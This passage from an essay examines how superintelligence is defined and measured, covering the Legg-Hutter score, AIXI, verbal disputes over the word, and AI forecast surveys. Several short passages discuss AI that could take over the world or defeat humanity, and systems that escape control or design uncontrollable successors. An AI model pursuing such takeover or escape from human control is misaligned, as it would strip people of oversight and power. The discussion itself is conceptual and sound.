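There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Human intelligence tests also reward this. Nearly everybody continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. An examiner who accepts only 10 is assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones.

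A toy case with three environments and two agents shows how the formula works. The switching game and the slide adapt examples by Legg and Hutter.

In the switching game, the agent presses one of two buttons each round, and earns 2^(−k) in round k if it pressed the other button in the previous round. An agent that always switches earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, or 1/2 in total. On the playground slide, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4) in round k. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns 2^(−k), where k is the round of the slide. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding down earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3. The last environment is one game of chess against a grandmaster, with a reward of 1 for winning.

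Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 10 bits long. The generalist plays both small games perfectly and loses at chess. The chess machine wins at chess but repeats the same action forever in the other two, so on the slide it always rests.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
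| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.083** | **0.005** |

The generalist scores about 17 times as high as the chess machine. An unweighted average of the rewards would put the chess machine ahead, 0.35 to 0.28, so the ranking depends on the weights. Chess also takes far more than ten bits to describe. At 1,000 bits, its weight would start with about 300 zeros after the decimal point, and skill at chess would not visibly change the score. Legg and Hutter welcome this result for the chess computer Deep Blue, which they consider too narrow to be generally intelligent.

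### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and uses the same weights to give simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then calculates the expected reward over every possible future course of actions and responses, and takes the best next action. It explores when what it might learn is likely to increase its reward later.

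AIXI is the best agent on average over all environments, but it does not win in every one. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player says yes again, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

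Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Even if K were known, AIXI would have far too many possible futures to consider. According to Genewein and colleagues, programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing resources to keep improving steadily. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained chatbot. AIXI is a method of learning, so for a fair comparison, it would first have to be given everything the chatbot has read.

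The scale therefore has a theoretical maximum but no human score, so nobody can say where on it superintelligence begins. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but could not say how people would do in complex ones. They thought some learning algorithms might not be far behind humans, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### Objections to the score

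K depends on the reference machine. In the toy case, a reference machine with a one-bit instruction for chess would give chess a weight of 1/2. If the other weights stayed the same, the chess machine would score just over 0.5, six times as much as the generalist. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change rankings, but they expected it to have little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Programs for one machine can run on another through a translator, so K changes by no more than the translator's length.

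Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can have an enormous effect on an agent's score. In one of their environments, one first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever, and the other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. They show how to choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so that every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. They can give AIXI nearly the lowest possible score by making its first action the one that leads to hell. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They call the score "entirely subjective".

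Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the worst ones unnatural. But they could not say what makes a machine natural. One researcher tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a short translator from a trusted machine doesn't help either, because somebody must first choose the machine to trust. The score can probably still distinguish a good learner from an agent that acts at random, which is an easy comparison. I don't expect it to establish which of two strong systems is more intelligent when reasonable choices of machine rank them differently.

 

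The weights are also open to challenge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Occam's razor helps an agent guess what its world is like, but that doesn't obviously make success in simple worlds more important. Pressing alternate buttons counts heavily in the score, while medicine and law each count for almost nothing because they take very long programs to describe.

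Genewein and colleagues reply that one could limit the score to tasks of "current and future human interest", or give such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and either change would need further assumptions. Somebody would also have to decide which tasks interest people, the question the verbal definitions left open.

Since K cannot be calculated, neither can the score. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but statisticians learn something useful by checking for many. Similarly, a test could try the agent in randomly generated environments and replace K with a calculable measure that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a test of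 this kind.

The C-Test, an older related test, asks people to continue sequences of letters. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. People's results were intuitively reasonable. Such tests can measure how well an agent finds patterns in small artificial problems, but a perfect score would not show whether the agent could run a company.

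### What undecidability means for testing

A property of programs is *decidable* if one procedure can examine any program and always determine, in finite time, whether the program has that property. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no property that depends only on a program's outputs for given inputs is decidable, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do. For example, a procedure can count the instructions in any program, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever print a 7.

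Alfonseca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this because he thinks intelligence depends on speed as well as output. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer every question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good its answers. Rice's theorem covers only properties shared by all programs with the same outputs, so it doesn't cover a property that depends on speed. Intelligence could still be undecidable, since Fox also proves that some properties outside the theorem are. He concludes that the question will stay open until somebody defines intelligence more exactly.

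Researchers can test systems without knowing whether intelligence is decidable. If it is undecidable, no single procedure can identify intelligence in every possible program. People could still establish that one particular system is intelligent, just as they can prove that a particular program stops although no procedure can settle this for all programs. An examiner who sets 1,000 problems and allows an hour for each will finish within 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but the result doesn't guarantee anything about other problems. A proof that intelligence is decidable might not help with those either, because a procedure that always finishes may still take longer than the age of the universe.

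### Is there one quantity to measure?

The Legg-Hutter score adds up performance without assuming that a single ability produces it, just as a decathlon score adds up ten events without assuming that one athletic ability explains them all. But people usually think of superintelligence as a single ability. Erler and Müller (2025) observe in *AI as IA* that the typical explanation of superintelligence starts from general human intelligence and adds "more of the same". This explanation fails if general intelligence doesn't exist.

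Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, because different problems need different abilities. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, criticized the evidence for it in the same Scientific American article. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this with a common "g factor". Lupyan replies that the tests reflect the values and conditions of a particular culture. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He attributes this to humanity's accumulated knowledge and to children spending less time learning to grow food, rather than to greater intelligence.

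Legg and Hutter are more favourable to intelligence tests, which they say give stable results, measure approximately the same thing and predict academic success. These findings, even if correct, are about people. Legg and Hutter also point out that a computer could combine separate programs for shapes, number sequences and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ score, and be almost useless at anything else. We can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated, but we cannot assume that a machine's abilities are. Doubts about general intelligence do not affect what Bostrom calls "domain-specific" superintelligence, which Erler and Müller illustrate with Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero.

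In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose measuring how fast an AI system acquires new skills. They use "superhuman adaptable intelligence" to mean AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, objected that brains are extremely general, because they could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answered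 that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's claim is about a brain without those limits, so the two sides are describing different things.

Part of their criticism of the Legg-Hutter score is mistaken. They write that it emphasizes ability over adaptability, but an agent earns or loses reward from the first round in an unfamiliar environment, so slow learners score lower. They also argue, partly from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. Under this theorem, no single method works best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their score, because it assumes that all environments have equal weight. An agent with limited resources could concentrate on the environments with the largest weights,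 but these are simple games rather than problems like protein folding.

Measuring learning speed still requires choosing tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and surgery in a year, while another learns each in a month. The answer to which learns faster overall depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the meaning of "useful" to others and do not specify how fast a superhuman learner must be. They require that the system be able to learn to beat humans at "any task humans can do", which is about as broad as Good's "all the intellectual activities".

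### Jagged abilities and the pass mark

AI looks most clearly superhuman in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. They also proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. As further examples, Genewein and colleagues cite a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer, and hundreds of manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch.

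They also report that today's models have clear limitations in continual learning, very long tasks that require a lot of context, and robust planning. Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends, much as a new employee gets better at a job over the first few months.

Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at superhuman performance on "virtually all" tasks. Whether a system with this profile meets it depends on how we list the tasks. If continual learning is one item among a hundred, the system can fail it and still pass the other 99. If the items are occupations, the same weakness could make it fail most of the list, because nearly all occupations involve some learning on the job. Goldfeder and colleagues would give this weakness more weight than any number of proofs, because they want to measure learning.

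Even with an agreed list of tasks, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on how we combine its scores. In the following invented example, a score of 100 matches the best human expert at each task.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 400 | 120 |
| Programming | 250 | 120 |
| Chemistry | 150 | 120 |
| Negotiation | 110 | 120 |
| Learning on the job | 40 | 120 |
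| **Average** | **190** | **120** |
| **Weakest task** | **40** | **120** |

If a superintelligence must average at least 150, system A passes and system B fails. If it must reach 150 on every task, both fail. If its weakest task only has to reach 100, so that no human expert is better at anything, B passes and A fails. The last two rules differ only in their pass mark, because the weakest task reaches a given score only when all the others do. Raising that mark from 100 to 150 changes the requirement from at least matching human experts on every task to outperforming them by a large margin.

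Averages let strengths make up for weaknesses, sometimes absurdly. A system that scored 800 in mathematical proof and zero in everything else would average 160 and count as superintelligent. Capping the credit for each task prevents this, and the Legg-Hutter score has such a cap, since no environment can give a reward above 1. But a cap of 200 per task would also lower system A's average to 140, so it would fail too. Requiring a system to outperform people at every task has the opposite drawback, because a single obscure weakness can disqualify it.

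The average also changes when we divide the tasks differently. Suppose we count learning on the job as three tasks, such as learning procedures, learning about colleagues and learning from mistakes, and system A scores 40 on each. Its average over seven tasks is then 147, so it now fails the original rule, although its abilities haven't changed.

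## How can you tell whether people disagree about superintelligence or only about the word?

Two people can agree on all five of system A's scores and still argue about whether it is a superintelligence, because they disagree about how to combine the scores. Further tests won't end that argument.

Philosophers call a disagreement that is only about a word a verbal dispute. In an example that William James made famous in 1907, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so once people separate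 the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the two sides disagree about what a word means and their whole disagreement arises from that. He thinks it would be too narrow to require that each side be right in its own sense of the word. Suppose two people both intend to use "superintelligence" exactly as Bostrom did, but one misremembers his definition. They mean the same thing by the word and one of them is wrong, yet they may still agree on everything about the machine they are discussing.

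Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on what each person believes about the system. If two engineers accept the same test results and expect the same behaviour from a system, but argue over whether it is a superintelligence, their dispute is verbal. If only one of them suspects that the company trained the system on the test answers, they disagree about the system, even if they use the same words. Many disputes are partly verbal, because the two sides mean different things by the word and also disagree about the facts.

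People can also seem to agree while meaning different things. Patel and Musk both named 2030, but only Musk meant a system more intelligent than all humans combined.

### Banning the word

Chalmers recommends a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth matters to the original dispute.
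3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer would still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife if they stopped using the word "murderer". But if astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet stopped using the word "planet", it would be hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they disagree on. They might still disagree about which definition would be most useful to science, but Chalmers doesn't count this as a disagreement about Pluto, because it bears on the original question only by settling what "planet" should mean.

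When people argue over what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each proposed meaning its own label. Superintelligence₁ might mean a system much better than the best human at nearly every cognitive task, and superintelligence₂ might mean a system that could defeat all of humanity in any contest. The two sides can then check whether they still disagree about when either will exist or what it would do.

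Yudkowsky had recommended something similar in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Albert thinks a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry thinks it doesn't. If they stop using the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says nobody has an auditory experience. Both are right, and neither has reason to deny the other's claim.

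Yudkowsky's version is stricter, because he warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one. He wants people to describe what they expect to observe and how it would work inside. This is good advice for "superintelligence", because someone could obey a simple ban on the word by saying "ASI" or "godlike AI" instead, without explaining anything. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years and congratulate themselves on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might discover that they expected very different things.

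### Where the method stops working

People can also disagree about the replacement words, such as "smarter" if we replace "superintelligence" with "a system far smarter than any human". Chalmers advises banning the disputed word too, and repeating the procedure until both sides accept the remaining words. The disagreement between Vinge and Chalmers about speed disappears at this second step, once they stop using "intelligent".

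Sometimes people run out of simpler words for their disagreement before they resolve it. Two people may agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If they ban "conscious", they have only words such as "experience", which raise the same question. Chalmers thinks they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that nobody can explain the dispute in simpler terms, so he does not conclude that they are arguing about a word. Others, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think that no real question about consciousness remains once we know what the brain does.

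Superintelligence is probably not a bedrock concept, at least when people define it by performance. Suppose two people agree on how well a system does every task, how fast, at what cost, and what would happen if its makers released it. If they still argue about whether it is superintelligent, they are probably arguing only about the word. But if one of them thinks that real intelligence requires consciousness, the argument may end in the same place as the one about the mouse.

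The method can also make a real disagreement look verbal. People often understand a concept without being able to put it into other words, so an opponent who can't do so on the spot has not lost the argument. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophical paper, warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers usually choose their words carefully. Headlines are presumably worded less carefully, so the burden is lighter for a dispute over a headline.

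Some verbal disputes are worth having. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where somebody's freedom or money may depend on what a word covers, and words such as "torture" that change how people judge an act. If a law banned superintelligence, people would still need to settle whether a company's system counted as one, even if they all agreed on what the system did.

### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

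*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* is a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI. Its author, RobertM, argues that many people misunderstand Anthropic because they think its chief executive believes in superintelligence. RobertM takes this belief to mean, roughly, that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much greater power to steer the world, and that it is practical to build a system with that intelligence.

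The post's main target is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone for hours, days or weeks. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each at about 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

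One critic replied that the country of geniuses is clearly a superintelligence and that Amodei clearly believes in it, though he expects it to solve problems more slowly than some others expect. RobertM answered that the achievements in the essay are not what a superintelligence would produce. Another critic quoted Bostrom's definitions and noted that they don't mention impact. He suggested a different title, saying that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does.

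If we ban the word, their positions look like this:

| Claim | RobertM | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build millions of fast copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Yes | Yes, possibly very soon |
| AI can become smarter still | Yes, vastly | Yes, and it probably will |
| The extra intelligence would quickly get round most of the obstacles that slow human progress | Yes | No, only some of them, and over time |

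RobertM and Amodei agree on the first claim and largely on the second. Whether the system in the first claim counts as a superintelligence is a question about the word. RobertM more or less conceded this. He admitted that his definition did not clearly exclude the country of geniuses, and later explained that he had been using the word "sloppily" for several ideas. One was that vast differences in intelligence can very quickly produce results that look like magic. He offered to use a better name for this idea if somebody found one.

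The AI Amodei describes arguably even meets RobertM's definition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines the country as 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, which is a very large gain in power to steer the world.

The third claim is about the world. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists several limits that more intelligence cannot simply remove. Cells grow at their own pace. Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories but lack the data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. Laws and habits take time to change, and nothing travels faster than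 light. He expects people and AI to find ways around some of these limits over the years, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with work on cells.

An invented example makes the disagreement more exact. Suppose human scientists need ten years to develop a treatment. They spend five years thinking and five years waiting for ten six-month rounds of experiments, which have to run one after another. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the thinking to 18 days, but the waiting remains, so the project still takes just over five years. Thinking a thousand times faster again saves less than three more weeks. But if a better mind can learn as much from two rounds as people learn from ten, the project takes about one year.

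Amodei grants that AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, but he thinks that some number of rounds is "irreducible". He guesses that powerful AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year. Both rates would speed up biology at least a hundredfold, but his views are consistent if AI can run any number of projects side by side and cannot shorten each one below a certain length.

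RobertM thinks the limits are much weaker. He points out that people differ greatly in intelligence despite having similar, very constrained brains, and that scientific institutions have failed to work out how some common illnesses spread. In the comments under *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a reader who agreed with him argued that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so experiments mostly save computation. Others objected that these laws don't describe what a dog is. Somebody still has to collect facts about living things, though perhaps far fewer than human scientists need.

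Amodei's own essay contains some evidence for RobertM's side. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They lacked an idea, not an experiment. Amodei thinks hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made. But one example cannot show how much of medicine is like CRISPR and how much is like particle physics, and neither man has measured this. Researchers could start by giving an AI and a human team the same unsolved problem and counting the experiments each needs.

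Some of the disagreement is about what people will allow. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which a reader quoted under the post, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. He said that an AI that didn't have to care about humans could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society there, but he thought there was a limit to how fast human society could be improved humanely. In reply to a similar suggestion, RobertM wrote that nobody can coherently believe in superintelligence and also prefer not to use it to reshape society rapidly. This is less convincing when restated without the word "superintelligence", because someone can believe that a machine could rebuild a city in a week and still want to give the residents a year to move out.

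The elimination is incomplete because Amodei took no part in the exchange. One reader suspected that he avoids talk of superintelligence because it would lose him political support. Amodei does write that he avoids "sci-fi" language because it puts people off, so his omissions are weak evidence of what he thinks is possible.

### A separate name for the stronger idea

Another name, which RobertM offers to use, might help. One proposal on LessWrong is "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that could outthink all of humanity strategically. The argument is that people will inevitably use "superintelligence" for weaker systems, including ones that are brilliant at some programming tasks but lose track of long projects. On this view, those who need the stronger idea should give it a name too clumsy for others to adopt instead of fighting over the popular word.

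Some people who seem to disagree turn out to agree once the two ideas are separated. The person who proposed the term thinks that everyone would probably die if somebody built an overwhelming superintelligence without getting its goals almost exactly right. He also thinks that people could build a system smarter than any individual human without everyone dying. Someone who says that "superintelligence can be safe" may mean only the second claim, which is compatible with the first.

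Several readers disliked the new term. One asked why anyone should give up the old word so quickly, since no common definition of it covers a system that is better than most people at a few tasks. This is a dispute about what the word *ought* to mean, like the one astronomers had over "planet" and Pluto. Chalmers regards that as a substantive question about how useful different meanings are.

Another reader objected that "overwhelming" doesn't describe intelligence alone. The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. A system could be overwhelming in 2027 but manageable in 2035, after people had improved their defences. This reader preferred one term for AI so intelligent that nobody could hope to control it, and another for any AI that could take over the world in its present state. Another suggestion was "takeover-capable AI", because people have often gained power over others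 without being much smarter.

Some of these objections remain when we ban every name. A system that people cannot control calls for different precautions from one that they can control but that could design an uncontrollable successor. People would have to avoid building the first kind or make sure of its goals beforehand. They could also limit the second kind's access to computers, so they would need to know how much computing power it needs to design the successor. The original proposal put both kinds of system under one label, and a new word can hide such distinctions just as the old one did.

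### The same trouble with AGI

The term AGI, for the level below superintelligence, has the same problem. In *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, lists six rival definitions, including OpenAI's, which is about outperforming people at work, and others that emphasize learning new skills or acting independently. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that people could simply point at from far away, when nobody needed to know exactly where generality began. Up close, it is a spread of separate points, which a system with uneven abilities reaches at different times.

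A dispute around New Year 2026 shows how hard it can be to get rid of the word. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Under that definition, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many disagreed with Ball, including Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

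If we replace "AGI" with this definition, the two sides can ask whether the model outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. But they might then disagree about whether "work" includes physical jobs, whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or to the wages paid for them, and whether a system that needs frequent correction is "highly autonomous". They would then have to ban these words too and ask, for example, whether the model could run a company's accounts for three months without help. Cotra wanted people to describe clearer milestones, whether or not they thought AGI had arrived.

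Toner advises people who want to talk about a very high level of ability to describe it, for instance as AI far more capable than today's. For those who want a single term, she recommends "superintelligence", which she thinks is still far enough away for the term to be useful, as "AGI" was twenty years ago. A LessWrong post that recommends *The term "AGI" is almost useless at this point* disagrees. It argues that superintelligence is not so far away in some domains, because AI systems do better when they use more computing power on each answer. Mathematics in 2026 supports this objection, since people in that field already need to specify whether they mean proving hard theorems or choosing which questions to ask.

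### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to defend a claim in a weak sense of the word and then draw a conclusion in a strong sense. For example:

- AI that outperforms the best expert in every field may exist by 2030, and such AI is superintelligent.
- A superintelligence could defeat all of humanity in any contest.
- Therefore, AI may be able to defeat all of humanity by 2030.

The first two statements can both be true, each under its own definition. The third does not follow from them just because they use the same word. It needs an argument that systems at the level of the best experts could defeat humanity, perhaps through numbers and speed, or would soon lead to systems that could. Such arguments exist, and Amodei's remark about his country of geniuses is the start of one.

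One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that Amodei is also talking about superintelligence, under another name. This is fair if superintelligence means a country of geniuses. But a listener thinking of the strong sense would wrongly conclude that Amodei expects machines to overcome every practical obstacle within days.

The opposite mistake is to treat someone who doubts one sense as if they doubted all of them. A reader who sees only the title of RobertM's post could easily make this mistake and conclude that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, does not expect machines to become much smarter than people. Amodei has also distinguished two senses of AGI, in remarks Schacht quotes in *Dario on AGI*. He believes in AGI if it means that AI gets steadily better until it is smarter than humans and then continues to improve, but considers it a "meaningless buzzword"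 if it means a single, separate threshold. A journalist could make him look like a believer or a sceptic by quoting only half of this answer.

Doubts about a method or a date cause similar confusion. A safety researcher who commented on *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by the writer Cal Newport, agreed with Newport that language models will not lead to superintelligence and that it will not arrive within five years. But the researcher strongly disagreed that this was a reason to stop talking about it, since another method could be found. If Newport thinks superintelligence is fundamentally impossible, like time travel, the researcher wanted him to say so openly. A survey that asked only whether people "believe in superintelligence" could not distinguish these two sceptics of language models from each other, or from someone who just expects superintelligence to arrive later.

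## How does the definition change the forecast date?

In autumn 2023, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered it gave an even chance by 2047. Another question was about "full automation of labor", which means that for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast of the 774 people who answered that question gave an even chance by 2116.

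An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the definitions are taken literally, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Both questions also included instructions to consider what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

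Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get the forecast dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Individual answers varied widely, and the average curve for high-level machine intelligence already reached 10 per cent in 2027.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. Unlike the question about tasks, the question about occupations did not tell people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and it came after questions on particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Picturing those jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have included physical work when they thought of occupations but not tasks, or imagined firms replacing their staff despite the instruction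 not to.

Another result from the survey counts against the explanation about physical work. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 answers, followed by science jobs with 77. None of the five most common categories was a manual trade. If people had given late dates because they were thinking of physical work, we would expect more of them to have named manual trades.

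The gap appears in more than one year's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. They put full automation of labour 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The forecast date for every task then moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, so how much researchers changed their minds also depends on the definition.

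### The same definition can also produce different dates

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the first group put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate answers, so the survey's date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

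Researchers can also be wrong about the future. The survey asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined answer was 27 years, or 2050, but AI solved one in 2026. Unlike "every task", whose scope people may dispute, a Millennium Prize problem has a published statement, so this forecast was about 24 years too late under any reading.

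In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers put a 50% chance of this between 2040 and 2050. They also asked how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Respondents expected this within another 30 years. A journalist could therefore have used the same survey to report either 2045 or 2075 as the date for "advanced AI".

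The 170 respondents were not typical AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of them were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group was the most eager to answer. Most AI research at the time was about specialised tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms.

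Even surveys that use the same abbreviation, HLMI, can define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which HLMI meant "human-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, HLMI means "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do every task at a lower cost than human workers. Machines that did 95 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, but at twice the cost, would meet the first definition but not the second, because they would not cover every task and would cost more than human workers.

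### Experts and company leaders since 2025

By 2025 the heads of AI companies were giving much earlier dates than most researchers. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported on a study in which the average expert expected slower progress than the companies did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Fortune (2025) that the difference may arise because people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join a company that is spending heavily on them. If so, the two groups would disagree even if they used the same definition.

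Later evidence favours the companies' forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they promised something within six months, a good estimate would have been six to 18 months.

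Todd scored forecasts about the near future, where people can check what happened, so his result doesn't mean that the companies' dates for superintelligence are nearly right. A chief executive can be good at predicting next year's models and still use "superintelligence" for something that nobody could check.

### A series of milestones

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the term AGI in its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the term with a series of milestones, each with a loose description and a stricter test. Each test is a thought experiment in which somebody brings the future system back to the present day.

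| Milestone | Loose description | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace all of an AI company's programmers | Is as productive alone as the company's programmers would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete | Is also an AC, and directs research as well as a staff on which everyone equals the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Far surpasses the best AI researcher | Leads the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median |
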